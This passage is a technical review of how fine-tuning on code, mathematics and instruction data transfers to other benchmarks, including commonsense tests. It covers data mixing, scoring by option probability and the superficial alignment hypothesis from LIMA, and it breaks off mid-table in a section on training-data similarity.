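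Fine-tuning on code nearly doubled the number of GSM8K problems the model solved, from 129 to 253 out of 1,319. It helped far more than fine-tuning on Goat, a mathematics dataset. Fine-tuning on MetaMath left the code score about the same.

The GSM8K gain is much too large to be chance. In the opposite direction, the score on the 2,000-question code test fell by 1.05 points. That loss could be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points if the two scores are treated as independent. Krishna and colleagues list this result as negative transfer, but the data show only a lack of clear transfer.

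The code test was also insensitive, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from mathematics training. Even training on Magicoder itself raised the score by only 7.8 points, whereas training on MetaMath raised the GSM8K score by 35. One likely reason is that the judge had to decide whether an answer matched a single reference solution, and two correct programs can look quite different. Running the programs would have been a fairer test.

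In the same table, training on paraphrases cut accuracy on shop reviews from 63.55% to 12.10%, which is worse than guessing among three labels. The model probably learned to answer with the wrong set of labels, rather than lost the ability to recognise negative reviews.

### Latent traits

Krishna and colleagues looked for order in the matrix with principal component analysis, a method that summarises a large table with a few recurring patterns. They first put every test on the same scale by subtracting its average score and dividing by its standard deviation. They then approximated each model's row of ten scores, $z_i$, as a weighted sum of four patterns:

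$$z_i \approx w_{i1}v_1 + w_{i2}v_2 + w_{i3}v_3 + w_{i4}v_4.$$

Each pattern $v_k$ contains one number per test and describes scores that tend to rise and fall together. Each weight $w_{ik}$ measures how strongly model $i$ shows the pattern. The researchers named the patterns after the tests with the highest values and called them *latent traits*. The reasoning trait combines GSM8K, Goat, code and, surprisingly, Flipkart. The other traits are sentiment, general language understanding and arithmetic with large numbers. That last trait explains an odd result in the table, where MetaMath slightly lowered the Goat score. GSM8K needs only small numbers, so practice on word problems may do nothing for long multiplication.

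These four patterns cover about 75% of the variation, but the analysis had only eleven rows and ten columns, and the top four patterns in a table of random numbers that size would typically cover around 80%. The traits are a convenient way to describe these particular models, but there is little reason yet to think they would reappear with other datasets or another base model.

The study is more convincing where the researchers changed one thing at a time. The original Flipkart data contain mostly positive reviews. When the researchers raised the share of negative reviews to half, the trained model's score on film reviews fell from 77.15% to 57.80%. Both training sets taught the same task in the same subject, so the drop came from the mix of labels. The model trained on the rebalanced data labeled far too many film reviews negative. Krishna and colleagues suggest that it may have relied on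 length, since negative reviews on Flipkart are longer than positive ones.

### Answer length and the low starting score

Length is also their main explanation for the code result. Goat's answers are short, while Magicoder's are closer in length to a worked GSM8K solution. After fine-tuning, a model's outputs on other tasks tended to fall between their old length and the length of the training answers. On this account, the model learned relevant arithmetic from Goat but also learned to answer too briefly for word problems, whereas training on Magicoder led to answers of a more useful length.

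If that is right, part of the "transfer from code to mathematics" is just a better answer format. The base score of 9.78% is one good reason to suspect this. In *MathAgent*, Yu, Rao and colleagues (2026) also tested the Llama 3.2 3B base model on GSM8K without worked examples, and it solved 25.8%, more than Krishna's code-trained model. The two teams used different prompts and marking, so it would be wrong to subtract one score from the other, but the base model could evidently do much more mathematics than 9.78% suggests. Krishna and colleagues also found that the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, a third of the size, reached 14.11% with three worked examples in its prompt.

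The classification datasets provide a rough control because they contain neither code nor mathematics. Training on Flipkart, Amazon reviews, film reviews or toxic comments raised GSM8K scores by 3 to 5 points, to between 12.66% and 14.59%. That is a third to a half of the 9.4-point gain from code training. Some of the remaining gain from code could still come from format. The classification datasets have only labels as answers, and training on them mostly left the length of a model's worked answers unchanged, although the toxic comments led to noticeably longer answers than the other label sets did. The study had no control with long answers on an unrelated subject.

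Krishna and colleagues instead attribute the classification gains to grammar, arguing that sorting reviews makes a model more sensitive to it and so helps the model turn a sentence into the right equation. As evidence, they show that the gains were larger on problems with certain grammatical relations, such as a number that is the object of an operation. This explanation is possible, but comparing the problems solved before and after training can't separate better parsing from better answering habits. They also report that the fine-tuned models stopped prematurely less often, which would improve the scores even if sensitivity to grammar hadn't changed.

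Another experiment makes the grammar explanation harder to judge. The team trained one model on Amazon reviews with correct star ratings and another on the same kind of reviews with deliberately wrong ones. The model trained on wrong ratings scored slightly higher on GSM8K, at 4.02% against 3.34%. So the labels didn't need to be right, which fits an explanation based on form. But both scores are far below the 12.97% of the Amazon model in the main matrix, which was supposedly trained on the same correct reviews as the model that scored 3.34%. The gap of nearly ten points between those two models is as large as the whole effect of code, which is a reason to be cautious about every single-run number in the table.

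### Which properties of code matter

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, fine-tuned models of 2.6 and 13 billion parameters on instruction data with and without code. The effect varied across reasoning tasks, and adding code during fine-tuning helped general reasoning less than adding it during pretraining.

In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which properties of code help. They gathered programming instructions that don't depend on a particular language and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write answers in ten programming languages. They matched the resulting 120,000 pairs with 120,000 pairs in ordinary language. They then altered the code answers in thirteen ways and trained separate models on each version. In total, they ran 3,331 experiments on models from five families,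 the largest with 8 billion parameters.

One of their examples is a short Python program that drops the vowels from a word and puts a full stop before each consonant. The table shows how some of the alterations change it.

| Alteration | Result | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Remove whitespace | all spaces, indentation and line breaks disappear | structural |
| Turn into pseudocode | `IF not vowel THEN append` | structural |
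| Turn into a flowchart | boxes and arrows: read a character, check for a vowel, append | structural |
| Turn into English steps | a numbered list of instructions with no code | structural |
| Translate into an invented language | `glorf add '.' ⊕ lower(chr)` | structural |
| Rename variables | `for var_4 in var_1:` | semantic |
| Replace keywords with nonsense | `garply i not in baz` | semantic |
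| Swap comments with those of other programs | "Read input" becomes "Walking" | semantic |
| Add misleading comments | a warning that the code may summon aliens | semantic |

They first compared the untrained model with versions trained on code, on ordinary language and on an equal mixture of the two. Across 14 models, training on code or the mixture gave the best result on 86% of the mathematics and code-understanding tasks, all the code-writing tasks and 64% of the language and general-knowledge tasks. Two of the four options include code, so one of them would come first half the time by chance. The 64% is therefore weak evidence that code helps with language tasks, while the 86% is stronger evidence that it helps with mathematics and code understanding. In the code-writing tasks, models that had learned to imitate GPT-4o-mini's style may have had an advantage, because GPT-4o-mini both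 wrote the training answers and marked the tests.

Nearly every alteration lowered scores. Structural changes lowered them more than semantic ones, especially on mathematics and code, and the difference was clearer in larger models. Waheed and colleagues conclude that models depend more on the structure of code than on meaningful names and comments.

Their other results complicate this conclusion. They count pseudocode and flowcharts as structural changes, but on tasks other than writing code, both often matched or beat the original code. Much of the damage must therefore come from the remaining structural changes. Step-by-step English descriptions of the same procedure, in the same order, generally gave the worst results. It may be more accurate to say that the training text has to show a procedure's branches and loops in some compact notation, which need not be a real programming language.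 Shorter versions of the text support this view, because cutting tokens often did no harm, although small models were more sensitive to such changes than large ones.

Models also learned well from code with false comments or nonsense keywords. Like the mislabelled Amazon reviews, these examples contain a lot of wrong information but have a regular form, which seems to be enough for much of the benefit.

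The choice of programming language had smaller effects. Waheed and colleagues trained some of the models on about 12,000 examples in a single language. Python was often best for tasks in ordinary language, perhaps because it reads more like English. Java and Rust often ranked near the top for mathematics, where scripting languages such as Python and PHP did worse as a group. The researchers suggest that the extra detail in non-scripting languages helps. For instance, Rust and Java programs specify what kind of value each variable holds, which Python programs usually don't. On language and code tasks, the ranking of programming languages depended mostly on the base model.

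### When mathematics helps with code

*Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the reverse of the popular asymmetry on type inference, the task of working out a function's type. A function's type describes what it takes in and returns. For example, a function that measures the length of a list takes a list and returns a whole number. He and colleagues asked models to infer the types of 188 functions from the standard library of Haskell, a programming language with strict types. A second version of the test replaces every meaningful name with a code such as `f1` or `T2`, so a model can't guess the answer from a name like `length`.

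They took released models that had received extra training on code or mathematics and compared them with the corresponding general models. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Specialised model | Extra training | Original names | Names removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | mathematics | +2.1 | +7.4 |
| Qwen2-Math 7B | mathematics | +2.7 | +7.5 |
| Qwen2-Math 72B | mathematics | +7.5 | +11.7 |
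| CodeGemma 7B | code | +4.3 | +4.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | code | +25.5 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 236B | code | +42.6 | +25.5 |
| Codestral 22B | code | +2.1 | −8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | code | +6.4 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | code | −4.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, largest version | code | +8.0 | −4.3 |

All three mathematics models improved on both versions, and they gained more on the version without names. The code models had mixed results, and most gained less without the names. He and colleagues infer that code training encourages models to rely on names, while mathematics training strengthens abstract deduction.

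Mathematics was the more reliable choice here, but code produced by far the largest gains. Three pairs are too few to establish much reliability, and on a test of 188 functions the smallest gains amount to four or five extra correct answers. The comparison also isn't controlled, because companies trained these models with their own data and methods, on far more text than a small instruction dataset contains, and the mathematics and code models mostly have different starting points. Still, the result shows that "code" covers more than one skill. Working out a type is more like writing a proof than writing a script, so it would make sense for mathematics to help.

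There is only weak evidence that fine-tuning on mathematics helps with ordinary programming problems. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on five mathematics sets of about 1,000 problems each, with answers from the same larger model. The base model solved 60.4% of HumanEval, and the fine-tuned versions solved between 58.5% and 64.0%. Three of the five improved, which the researchers describe as positive transfer to programming. However, HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the best version solved six more than the base model and the worst solved three fewer. Random variation could easily produce that range. The results rule out a large effect in either direction, but detecting a small one would require a much larger test.

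The reversal is clearer when the task is to choose among answers. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to teach a small model to compare several candidate solutions and pick the best. Training on mathematics improved its choices in code, while training on code brought only limited and less stable gains in mathematics. One proposed reason is that the reward is less reliable for code. A buggy program can pass an incomplete set of tests, so training sometimes rewards the wrong choice, whereas a final number in mathematics is easy to check. This reason doesn't apply directly to supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward, but it suggests that the direction of transfer can depend on how clean each dataset is as well as on the subjects.

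Two larger training efforts found no benefit in the direction that the rule of thumb predicts. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, transfer failed in both directions. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports controlled changes to a 10-trillion-token corpus, in which code competed with complex mathematical reasoning. Data with explicitly structured reasoning helped with mathematics, but pure code did not. This result fits Waheed and colleagues' finding that flowcharts and pseudocode can substitute for programs, though it concerns a much larger scale of training.

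In these studies, data from the tested subject usually bring the largest gain, provided that they also match the kind of problem, which Goat's data did not do for GSM8K. Beyond that, surface resemblance predicts little. The form of the answers can matter as much as their content, and the base model also matters a great deal. The asymmetry has much weaker support. Its clearest demonstration comes from one small model with a very low starting score, on a code test where scores hardly changed even after code training. Under other conditions the effect shrinks, disappears or reverses.

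### Mixing the two

If neither subject can replace the other, the obvious solution is to train on both. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition*, studied mixtures of mathematics, code and general instructions. Mathematics and code kept improving with more examples, while general abilities levelled off after about a thousand. Mixing helped when data were scarce but caused conflicts when data were plentiful. A plausible explanation is that a model with few examples benefits from any practice at answering, while a model with many examples of each kind has already had that practice, so mixing only adds competition between subjects.

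Dong and colleagues also found that the amount of added data mattered more than its proportion, so a recipe that gives only percentages, such as 30% code and 70% mathematics, leaves out the more important number. Waheed and colleagues later varied the proportion of code in mixtures with ordinary language, using two small Qwen3 models. More code generally helped, but mathematics scores were the most sensitive to the proportion.

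With hundreds of possible tasks, trying every mixture is out of the question. Chanda and colleagues developed a way to calculate one from the behaviour of models instead of from the similarity of texts. They fine-tune a separate model on each task and then check how well the models predict one another's answers. The affinity between tasks $i$ and $j$ is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}_{j}\left[\log\frac{P_i(y \mid x)}{P_j(y \mid x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{i}\left[\log\frac{P_j(y \mid x)}{P_i(y \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

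where $P_i$ is the probability from the model trained on task $i$, and $\mathbb{E}_j$ is an average over examples of task $j$. Suppose each model gives the other task's answers half the probability that the specialist does. Both logarithms are then −0.69, and so is the affinity. A value near zero means that the two models are almost interchangeable.

The share $p_i$ of each task in the mixture comes from maximising

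$$\beta\sum_i p_i\sum_j S_{ij} - \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j,$$

with shares that add up to 1. The first part favours tasks that have a lot in common with the rest of the pool. The second discourages spending the budget on near-duplicates, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between them. Chanda and colleagues also add a constant to each task's affinity with itself, without which the calculation puts everything on a single task. From a pool of 309 tasks, the method gave some weight to 206.

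They trained three base models on 25,000 or 50,000 examples from this mixture and compared it with five alternatives, including equal shares and shares proportional to dataset size. The mixture had the best score in 32 of 36 combinations of model, number of examples and benchmark. On the two older models, it led the next-best method by an average of 1.2 to 1.5 points. On Qwen3.5-9B, the average lead was 3.2 points with 25,000 examples and 5.6 with 50,000.

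Some of the largest gaps on Qwen3.5-9B probably arise because the alternative methods damaged the model. With 25,000 examples, one competing method scored 12.77% on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with up to ten options per question, which is close to guessing. A mixture with equal shares scored 23.74%, and the new mixture scored 54.91%. A capable model doesn't lose that much knowledge from a short training run, so a disrupted answer format is the likelier cause. The main results also omit the base models' scores, so readers can't tell how much of the lead comes from improvement and how much from avoiding harm. On the mathematics benchmark, the lead over the best alternative ranged from 0.08 to 2.98 points, and it was less than half a point in four of the six comparisons.

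## Does fine-tuning improve commonsense reasoning?

Fine-tuning on mathematics or code usually changes commonsense scores very little if the training data exclude the commonsense benchmarks' questions. General instruction tuning has larger and mostly positive effects, but their size depends on how the evaluation determines the model's answers. Many individual answers can also change even when the average score stays about the same.

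### Two ways to score an answer

Most of the evidence comes from four tests. HellaSwag offers four endings to a scene. WinoGrande, by Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), has sentences with a blank and two candidates to fill it. PIQA describes a practical goal and two possible ways to reach it, and ARC has school science questions in an Easy and a Challenge set. Researchers disagree about which of these tests measure commonsense. Wei and colleagues group ARC with tests of factual knowledge and WinoGrande with pronoun puzzles. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count HellaSwag as a language test and ARC as a logic test.

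Many evaluations never ask the model to write an answer. They attach each option $o$ to the question $q$ and add up the log probabilities of the option's tokens:

$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{t} \log P(o_t \mid q, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}).$$

The option with the highest total log probability counts as the model's choice. Each token adds a negative term, so longer options tend to have lower totals, and a common variant divides by length to correct for this. Suppose the right ending has 20 tokens with an average log probability of −2.0, and a wrong one has 12 tokens with an average of −2.6. The totals are −40 and −31.2, so only the length-adjusted score picks the right ending. For WinoGrande, evaluators usually put each candidate in the blank and compare the probabilities of the words that follow it.

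The alternative is to let the model write a reply, often with some reasoning first, and have a program extract the choice.

In one WinoGrande problem, Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, and the model has to work out which of them had less time to get ready for school. Here is how the two methods might score it before and after training on code, with invented numbers:

| | Base model | After training on code |
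|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the rest of the sentence after "Robert" | −9.0 | −11.2 |
| Log probability of the rest of the sentence after "Samuel" | −9.8 | −11.9 |
| Result by option probability | Robert (correct) | Robert (correct) |
| Written reply, with worked examples for the base model only | "Robert" | a Python function that compares two times |
| Result by written reply | correct | no answer found, so wrong |

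Training made both sentences less likely without changing which one ranked higher, so the first method shows no change. The second method shows a decline, although the model may be as able to identify the correct answer as before.

Harmon and colleagues saw a very similar result with Qwen's code models. When they prompted the models in chat format without worked examples, the models sometimes answered ordinary questions with code that contained the answer, and seemed to have forgotten a great deal. They seemed to have forgotten much less when the prompt included worked examples.

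### General instructions

FLAN, a 2021 instruction-tuned model, beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun tasks. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on six of the seven tasks and on ARC. The ± figures show the spread across wordings of the instruction.

| Test | What the model does | Base model | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | finishes a passage | 57.0 | 56.4 ± 0.5 |
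| StoryCloze | finishes a short story | 79.5 | 92.2 ± 1.3 |
| COPA | picks a cause or an effect | 90.0 | 90.6 ± 2.0 |
| WinoGrande | fills a blank | 68.3 | 67.3 ± 2.5 |
| WSC273 | resolves a pronoun | 81.0 | 80.8 ± 3.7 |
| DPR | resolves a pronoun | 54.6 | 60.3 ± 3.5 |
| ARC-Easy | answers a science question | 76.4 | 79.5 ± 0.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | answers a harder science question | 42.0 | 61.7 ± 1.4 |

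Wei and colleagues attribute the flat results to tasks that ask the model to finish a passage. A base model already does this in pretraining, so an instruction to do it adds almost nothing. This explanation fits the HellaSwag result and the large gain on ARC-Challenge, where the model has to answer a question. But StoryCloze also asks for an ending, and its score rose by almost 13 points. FLAN still led on StoryCloze when both prompts included worked examples, scoring 93.3% to the base model's 83.7%.

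The two models also received different prompts. The base model got prompts written for GPT-3, while FLAN got instructions and, on classification tasks, a list of the possible answers. Wei and colleagues added the list because a model can spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes", which lowers the probability of "yes" itself. The list may account for part of FLAN's gain on ARC-Challenge.

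Harmon and colleagues provide more recent evidence, based on written answers. They compared base models with the instruction-tuned versions that the developers released, which had far more training than a few thousand examples. Their commonsense category combines PIQA with CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options. They counted how many questions went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, as percentages of all questions:

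| Base model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.8 | 7.0 | +3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.5 | 5.4 | +12.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.7 | 3.9 | +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7.5 | 3.7 | +3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 | 6.9 | +4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 10.9 | 11.7 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 10.6 | 8.1 | +2.5 |

The standard deviations of the two counts are at most 1.0. Most of the models improved, and Harmon and colleagues think instruction tuning mainly helped the models use knowledge they already had. The 3-billion-parameter Coder model's average fell by less than a point, but more than a fifth of its answers changed.

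Some of those changes are luck, because a model that guesses twice can be right once and wrong once. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the lucky changes from both columns. For a test with $k$ options and accuracies $a_{\text{before}}$ and $a_{\text{after}}$, the estimate is

$$\frac{(1-a_{\text{before}})(1-a_{\text{after}})}{k-1}.$$

This estimate is probably too small, because it assumes that lucky guesses before training and mistakes after training fall on unrelated questions. Suppose a model scores 80% on PIQA both before and after training. Each question has two options, so 20% wrong answers imply about 20% lucky ones, and the model is guessing on about 40% of the questions. If it guesses afresh on the same questions after training, about 10% of all answers will change from right to wrong by chance. The formula gives only 4%, so the other six percentage points would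 be mistaken for forgetting.

A real model's answers aren't independent guesses on each run, so the true error is likely smaller. Extra training seems to have barely changed Intellect-2, and its results moved very little in either direction. This is some evidence that chance alone doesn't produce large counts. Running the base model twice and counting the changes would test this directly.

### Code

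Abed, Lukic and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks*, fine-tuned Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, on programming problems with written reasoning and tested solutions. They used a memory-saving form of LoRA at rank 16 and made ten passes over the data. With 25,000 examples, the HumanEval score rose from 45.7% to 56.1%. The commonsense scores hardly moved:

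| Test | Base model | 5,000 examples | 25,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, plain sum | 55.88 | 55.22 | 55.50 |
| HellaSwag, length-adjusted | 73.76 | 73.00 | 73.32 |
| WinoGrande | 75.93 | 76.09 | 76.01 |

Abed and colleagues give no error bars, but the changes are small enough to be due to chance. WinoGrande's development set has 1,267 questions, so the rise from 75.93% to 76.01% amounts to one more correct answer, and the standard error is about 1.2 points. On HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, the score fell by 0.4 points, and the standard error is half a point.

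The choice of scoring rule changed the scores far more than the training did. The same base model scores 55.88% or 73.76% on HellaSwag depending on whether the evaluation adjusts for length. A comparison between two papers that use different rules could therefore show an 18-point gap without any training.

Abed and colleagues conclude that the model kept its general abilities. Their averages support this, but option probabilities can't show whether the model would now answer an everyday question by writing a program.

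### Mathematics

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the most direct positive result in *LightReasoner*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was already heavily pretrained on mathematics, on material from GSM8K. The trained model scored higher on three tests outside mathematics: CommonsenseQA rose from 62.6% to 64.2%, HellaSwag from 46.2% to 47.4%, and ARC-Challenge from 42.8% to 45.6%.

These gains come from LightReasoner, which differs from ordinary supervised fine-tuning on every token of a complete solution. LightReasoner compares the model's next-token probabilities with those of a weaker model and keeps only the steps where the two differ strongly. It then trains the model towards the tokens whose probabilities are highest relative to the weaker model's. Suppose the model gives "4" a probability of 0.8 and "5" a probability of 0.2, while the weaker model gives them 0.2 and 0.4.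 The ratios are 4 and 0.5, which are scaled to sum to 1, giving target probabilities of 0.89 and 0.11.

LightReasoner's commonsense gains are not evidence for plain SFT, because the commonsense table compares LightReasoner only with the base model. Wang and colleagues also ran plain SFT on 3,952 correct GSM8K solutions that the model had written itself, which raised its GSM8K score from 42.5% to 69.2%. The closest to a general test with an SFT score is the science and mathematics part of MMLU, where plain SFT lowered the score from 49.8% to 47.7% and LightReasoner raised it to 54.9%.

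Even LightReasoner's gains are uncertain. CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge usually have about 1,200 test questions each, so two separate scores need to differ by about four points to rule out chance. Wang and colleagues also test each model with the prompt that suits it best. On GSM8K, changing the prompt raised the base model's score from 38.4% to 42.5%, more than any of the commonsense gains.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which was trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, had the largest drop in this evidence. In Harmon and colleagues' commonsense category, 26.0% of its answers went from right to wrong and 6.0% from wrong to right. But when they read individual answers, they found that the model often ignored the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages, so much of the 20-point fall is probably due to failure to answer in the required form.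 Performance on MC-TACO, a test of commonsense about time, also fell after supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, which is another possible exception to the general pattern of small changes.

Researchers who train models on mathematics often use commonsense tests to check whether the training has harmed other abilities. For example, *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) averages scores on six such tests after training on MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics problems. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes making only one pass over mathematics or code data to limit the loss of general abilities. A stable commonsense score after one pass is weak evidence about the effect of ten passes.

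### Training on the benchmarks themselves

Many papers report much larger commonsense gains because they train on the benchmarks' own training sets. Commonsense170K, a popular dataset for this, combines about 170,000 training questions from eight benchmarks, including HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA and both parts of ARC. Papers that use it typically test on held-out questions from the same eight benchmarks. This measures how well a method learns the tasks it was trained on, which is useful for comparing versions of LoRA, but it doesn't measure transfer to unseen tasks.

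In Sakaguchi and colleagues' original results, the best models of 2019 scored 59.4% on WinoGrande after training on 800 of its problems and 79.1% after training on about 41,000. The additional training problems from the same task raised the score by nearly 20 points, while Abed and colleagues' code data added one correct answer.

*Least but not Last* (2026) reports an average of 84.6% on the same eight benchmarks for one version of LLaMA-2 7B fine-tuned for commonsense, with a standard deviation of 0.17 over four runs. This small deviation doesn't make the score evidence of transfer. The paper measures the loss of other abilities separately, and that measure is more relevant to unseen tasks.

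Sakaguchi and colleagues used WinoGrande as training data for five related benchmarks and set new records on all of them, including 90.6% on COPA. This is a middle case, closer to transfer within a subject. They were cautious about the results because models may rely on the same accidental cues in several datasets. In some of the problems they filtered out, a model could match a positive word with the more positively described person without understanding the situation.

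### Why the changes are small

The tests leave the models in these studies plenty of room to improve. People score 94.0% on WinoGrande and 95.6% on HellaSwag, while Phi-2 scored about 76% and 74%, even with the length adjustment. A high score would not have prevented a loss in any case. A ceiling on scores may matter more for larger models. In Harmon and colleagues' results, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gained fewer correct answers than the 7-billion one, but it also had fewer wrong answers left to correct.

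A better explanation for the flat HellaSwag scores is that pretraining already taught the model whatever the test measures. Scoring by option probability relies on what the model learned in pretraining and doesn't require it to follow an instruction. Fine-tuning on code or arithmetic adds little information about everyday scenes, so there is no obvious reason for the model to rank the endings better afterward. This explanation is also consistent with the larger gains from instruction tuning when the model has to write its answer. The StoryCloze results are harder to explain this way.

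The scoring also misses real changes, though it is hard to tell how many. Scoring by option probabilities doesn't capture changes in how a model replies. Abed and colleagues report a net gain of one correct answer on WinoGrande, but not how many individual answers changed.

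## Why can about a thousand examples change so much?

A thousand examples are very little text compared with pretraining. LIMA, the best-known small instruction dataset, has about 750,000 tokens, while the base model fine-tuned on it had already trained on more than a trillion. Yet a dataset of this size can turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions, including kinds of question the dataset doesn't contain. A popular explanation is that the model already has the knowledge and skills, and fine-tuning only teaches it how to present them. This explains the results fairly well for chat but much less well for mathematics, where scores keep rising long after the model has learned the format.

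### LIMA and the style hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this explanation the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and that later training shows it which of the many kinds of text it can already produce suits a conversation with a user. A small dataset should be enough for that.

The researchers collected 1,000 examples with varied prompts but a consistent style of answer. Of these, 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing, and 50 from a collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. They then fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on several passes through this set.

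In the main test, crowd workers saw LIMA's answer to a prompt next to another model's and chose the better one, or neither. Across 300 prompts, they rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than a version of the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

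Zhou and colleagues also graded LIMA's answers to 20 prompts with no related example in the training data, such as a request for a stand-up routine. They judged 45% excellent and 20% failures, compared with 50% and 12% in their main sample of 50 prompts, most of which did have a related example. Twenty prompts are too few to show whether the difference is real, but LIMA clearly didn't need a related example for every kind of request.

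LIMA's 1,000 training examples each consist of one prompt and one answer, and in ten live conversations the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. When the researchers added 30 example conversations and trained the base model again, the new model failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty conversations can't teach a model much about the world, so pretraining must have supplied most of what it needed to hold a conversation.

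In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, filtering the Stack Exchange training examples for quality and style raised the average helpfulness of the model's answers by half a point on a six-point scale, as rated by ChatGPT. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples made no difference.

### What preferences miss

People and language models can judge an answer's tone and layout at a glance, but checking its reasoning takes more work. Preference tests are therefore most sensitive to tone and layout, which favours the hypothesis because those are the features that fine-tuning should change if the hypothesis is correct.

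Harada and colleagues saw no substantial benchmark gain from LIMA's carefully selected examples over random samples of Alpaca or UltraChat. This is evidence against the value of hand-picking, at least for models of about 7 billion parameters, but it doesn't contradict the claim that a thousand examples can be enough.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the style claim more directly. They fine-tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on LIMA and others on 1,000 examples of a specific task. One task was GSM8K, and another was SubQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They measured accuracy and had GPT-4o choose the better answer, using the prompt from the LIMA study.

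| Test | Measure | Trained on LIMA | Trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| GSM8K | preferred by the judge | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| SubQA | correct answers | 21% | 36% |
| SubQA | preferred by the judge | 20% | 57% |

On GSM8K, the judge nearly always preferred the model that got 85% of the problems wrong. A preference test alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about which model was better at mathematics.

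The accuracy gap probably has more than one cause. The second model trained on GSM8K's own training problems, so it also learned the answer format usually used to grade this benchmark. To separate format from reasoning, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o label the mistakes made by the base model and by versions trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew.

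They also report that total mistakes on GSM8K correlate more closely with reasoning errors ($r^2$ = 0.98) than with formatting errors ($r^2$ = 0.93). That adds little, because each correlation rests on four versions of the model and both values are high. The two kinds of error level off at different points, which is better evidence.

Across mathematics, code and other tasks, accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

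$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. If $b$ is 5, ten times as many examples multiply accuracy by about 1.6, which would take a model from 30% to 48%. The relation has to break down eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but on GSM8K it held all the way to the full training set. That is hard to square with the idea that fine-tuning teaches only a format, which the models had picked up by the hundredth example.

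### Early generalisation

The first hundred or so examples also have a large effect on tasks outside the training data. In *The Right Time Matters*, He, Ding and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three large collections of language tasks and tested it on held-out tasks. They saved a checkpoint every ten training steps of 16 examples each, so they could follow the model's progress every 160 examples.

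On one collection, scores for matching the reference answer rose from about 15 to over 35 by the first checkpoint. On all three collections, the average loss on the held-out tasks reached its minimum within 50 steps, or 800 examples. Patterns of attention-head activity can also change quickly during fine-tuning.

Much of the early jump may come from learning the expected answer format. One task in the collections asks whether a sentence from a court ruling overturns an earlier decision, and the reference answer is either "overruling" or "non-overruling". If a base model gives the right label but then invents another example, it scores zero on exact match. Learning to stop after the label would fix that, even if the model understood the law no better.

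"Unseen" is also used more loosely here than in the FLAN study, which removed whole clusters of related tasks from training. For one collection, He and colleagues randomly split 1,825 tasks into 1,600 for training and 225 for testing, so many test tasks probably had close relatives in the training data. They make a similar point and conclude that apparent zero-shot generalisation depends on similarity between individual training and test examples.

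### Changing the order of the data

To measure that similarity, they joined each example's instruction and answer into one text and ran it through a small language model that represents a text as a list of 384 numbers. The similarity of two lists $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and values near zero mean that the texts have little in common. For each training example, they combined its average similarity to the test set with its similarity to the closest test item. The invented numbers below show why they used both:

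| Training example | Similarity to three test items | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

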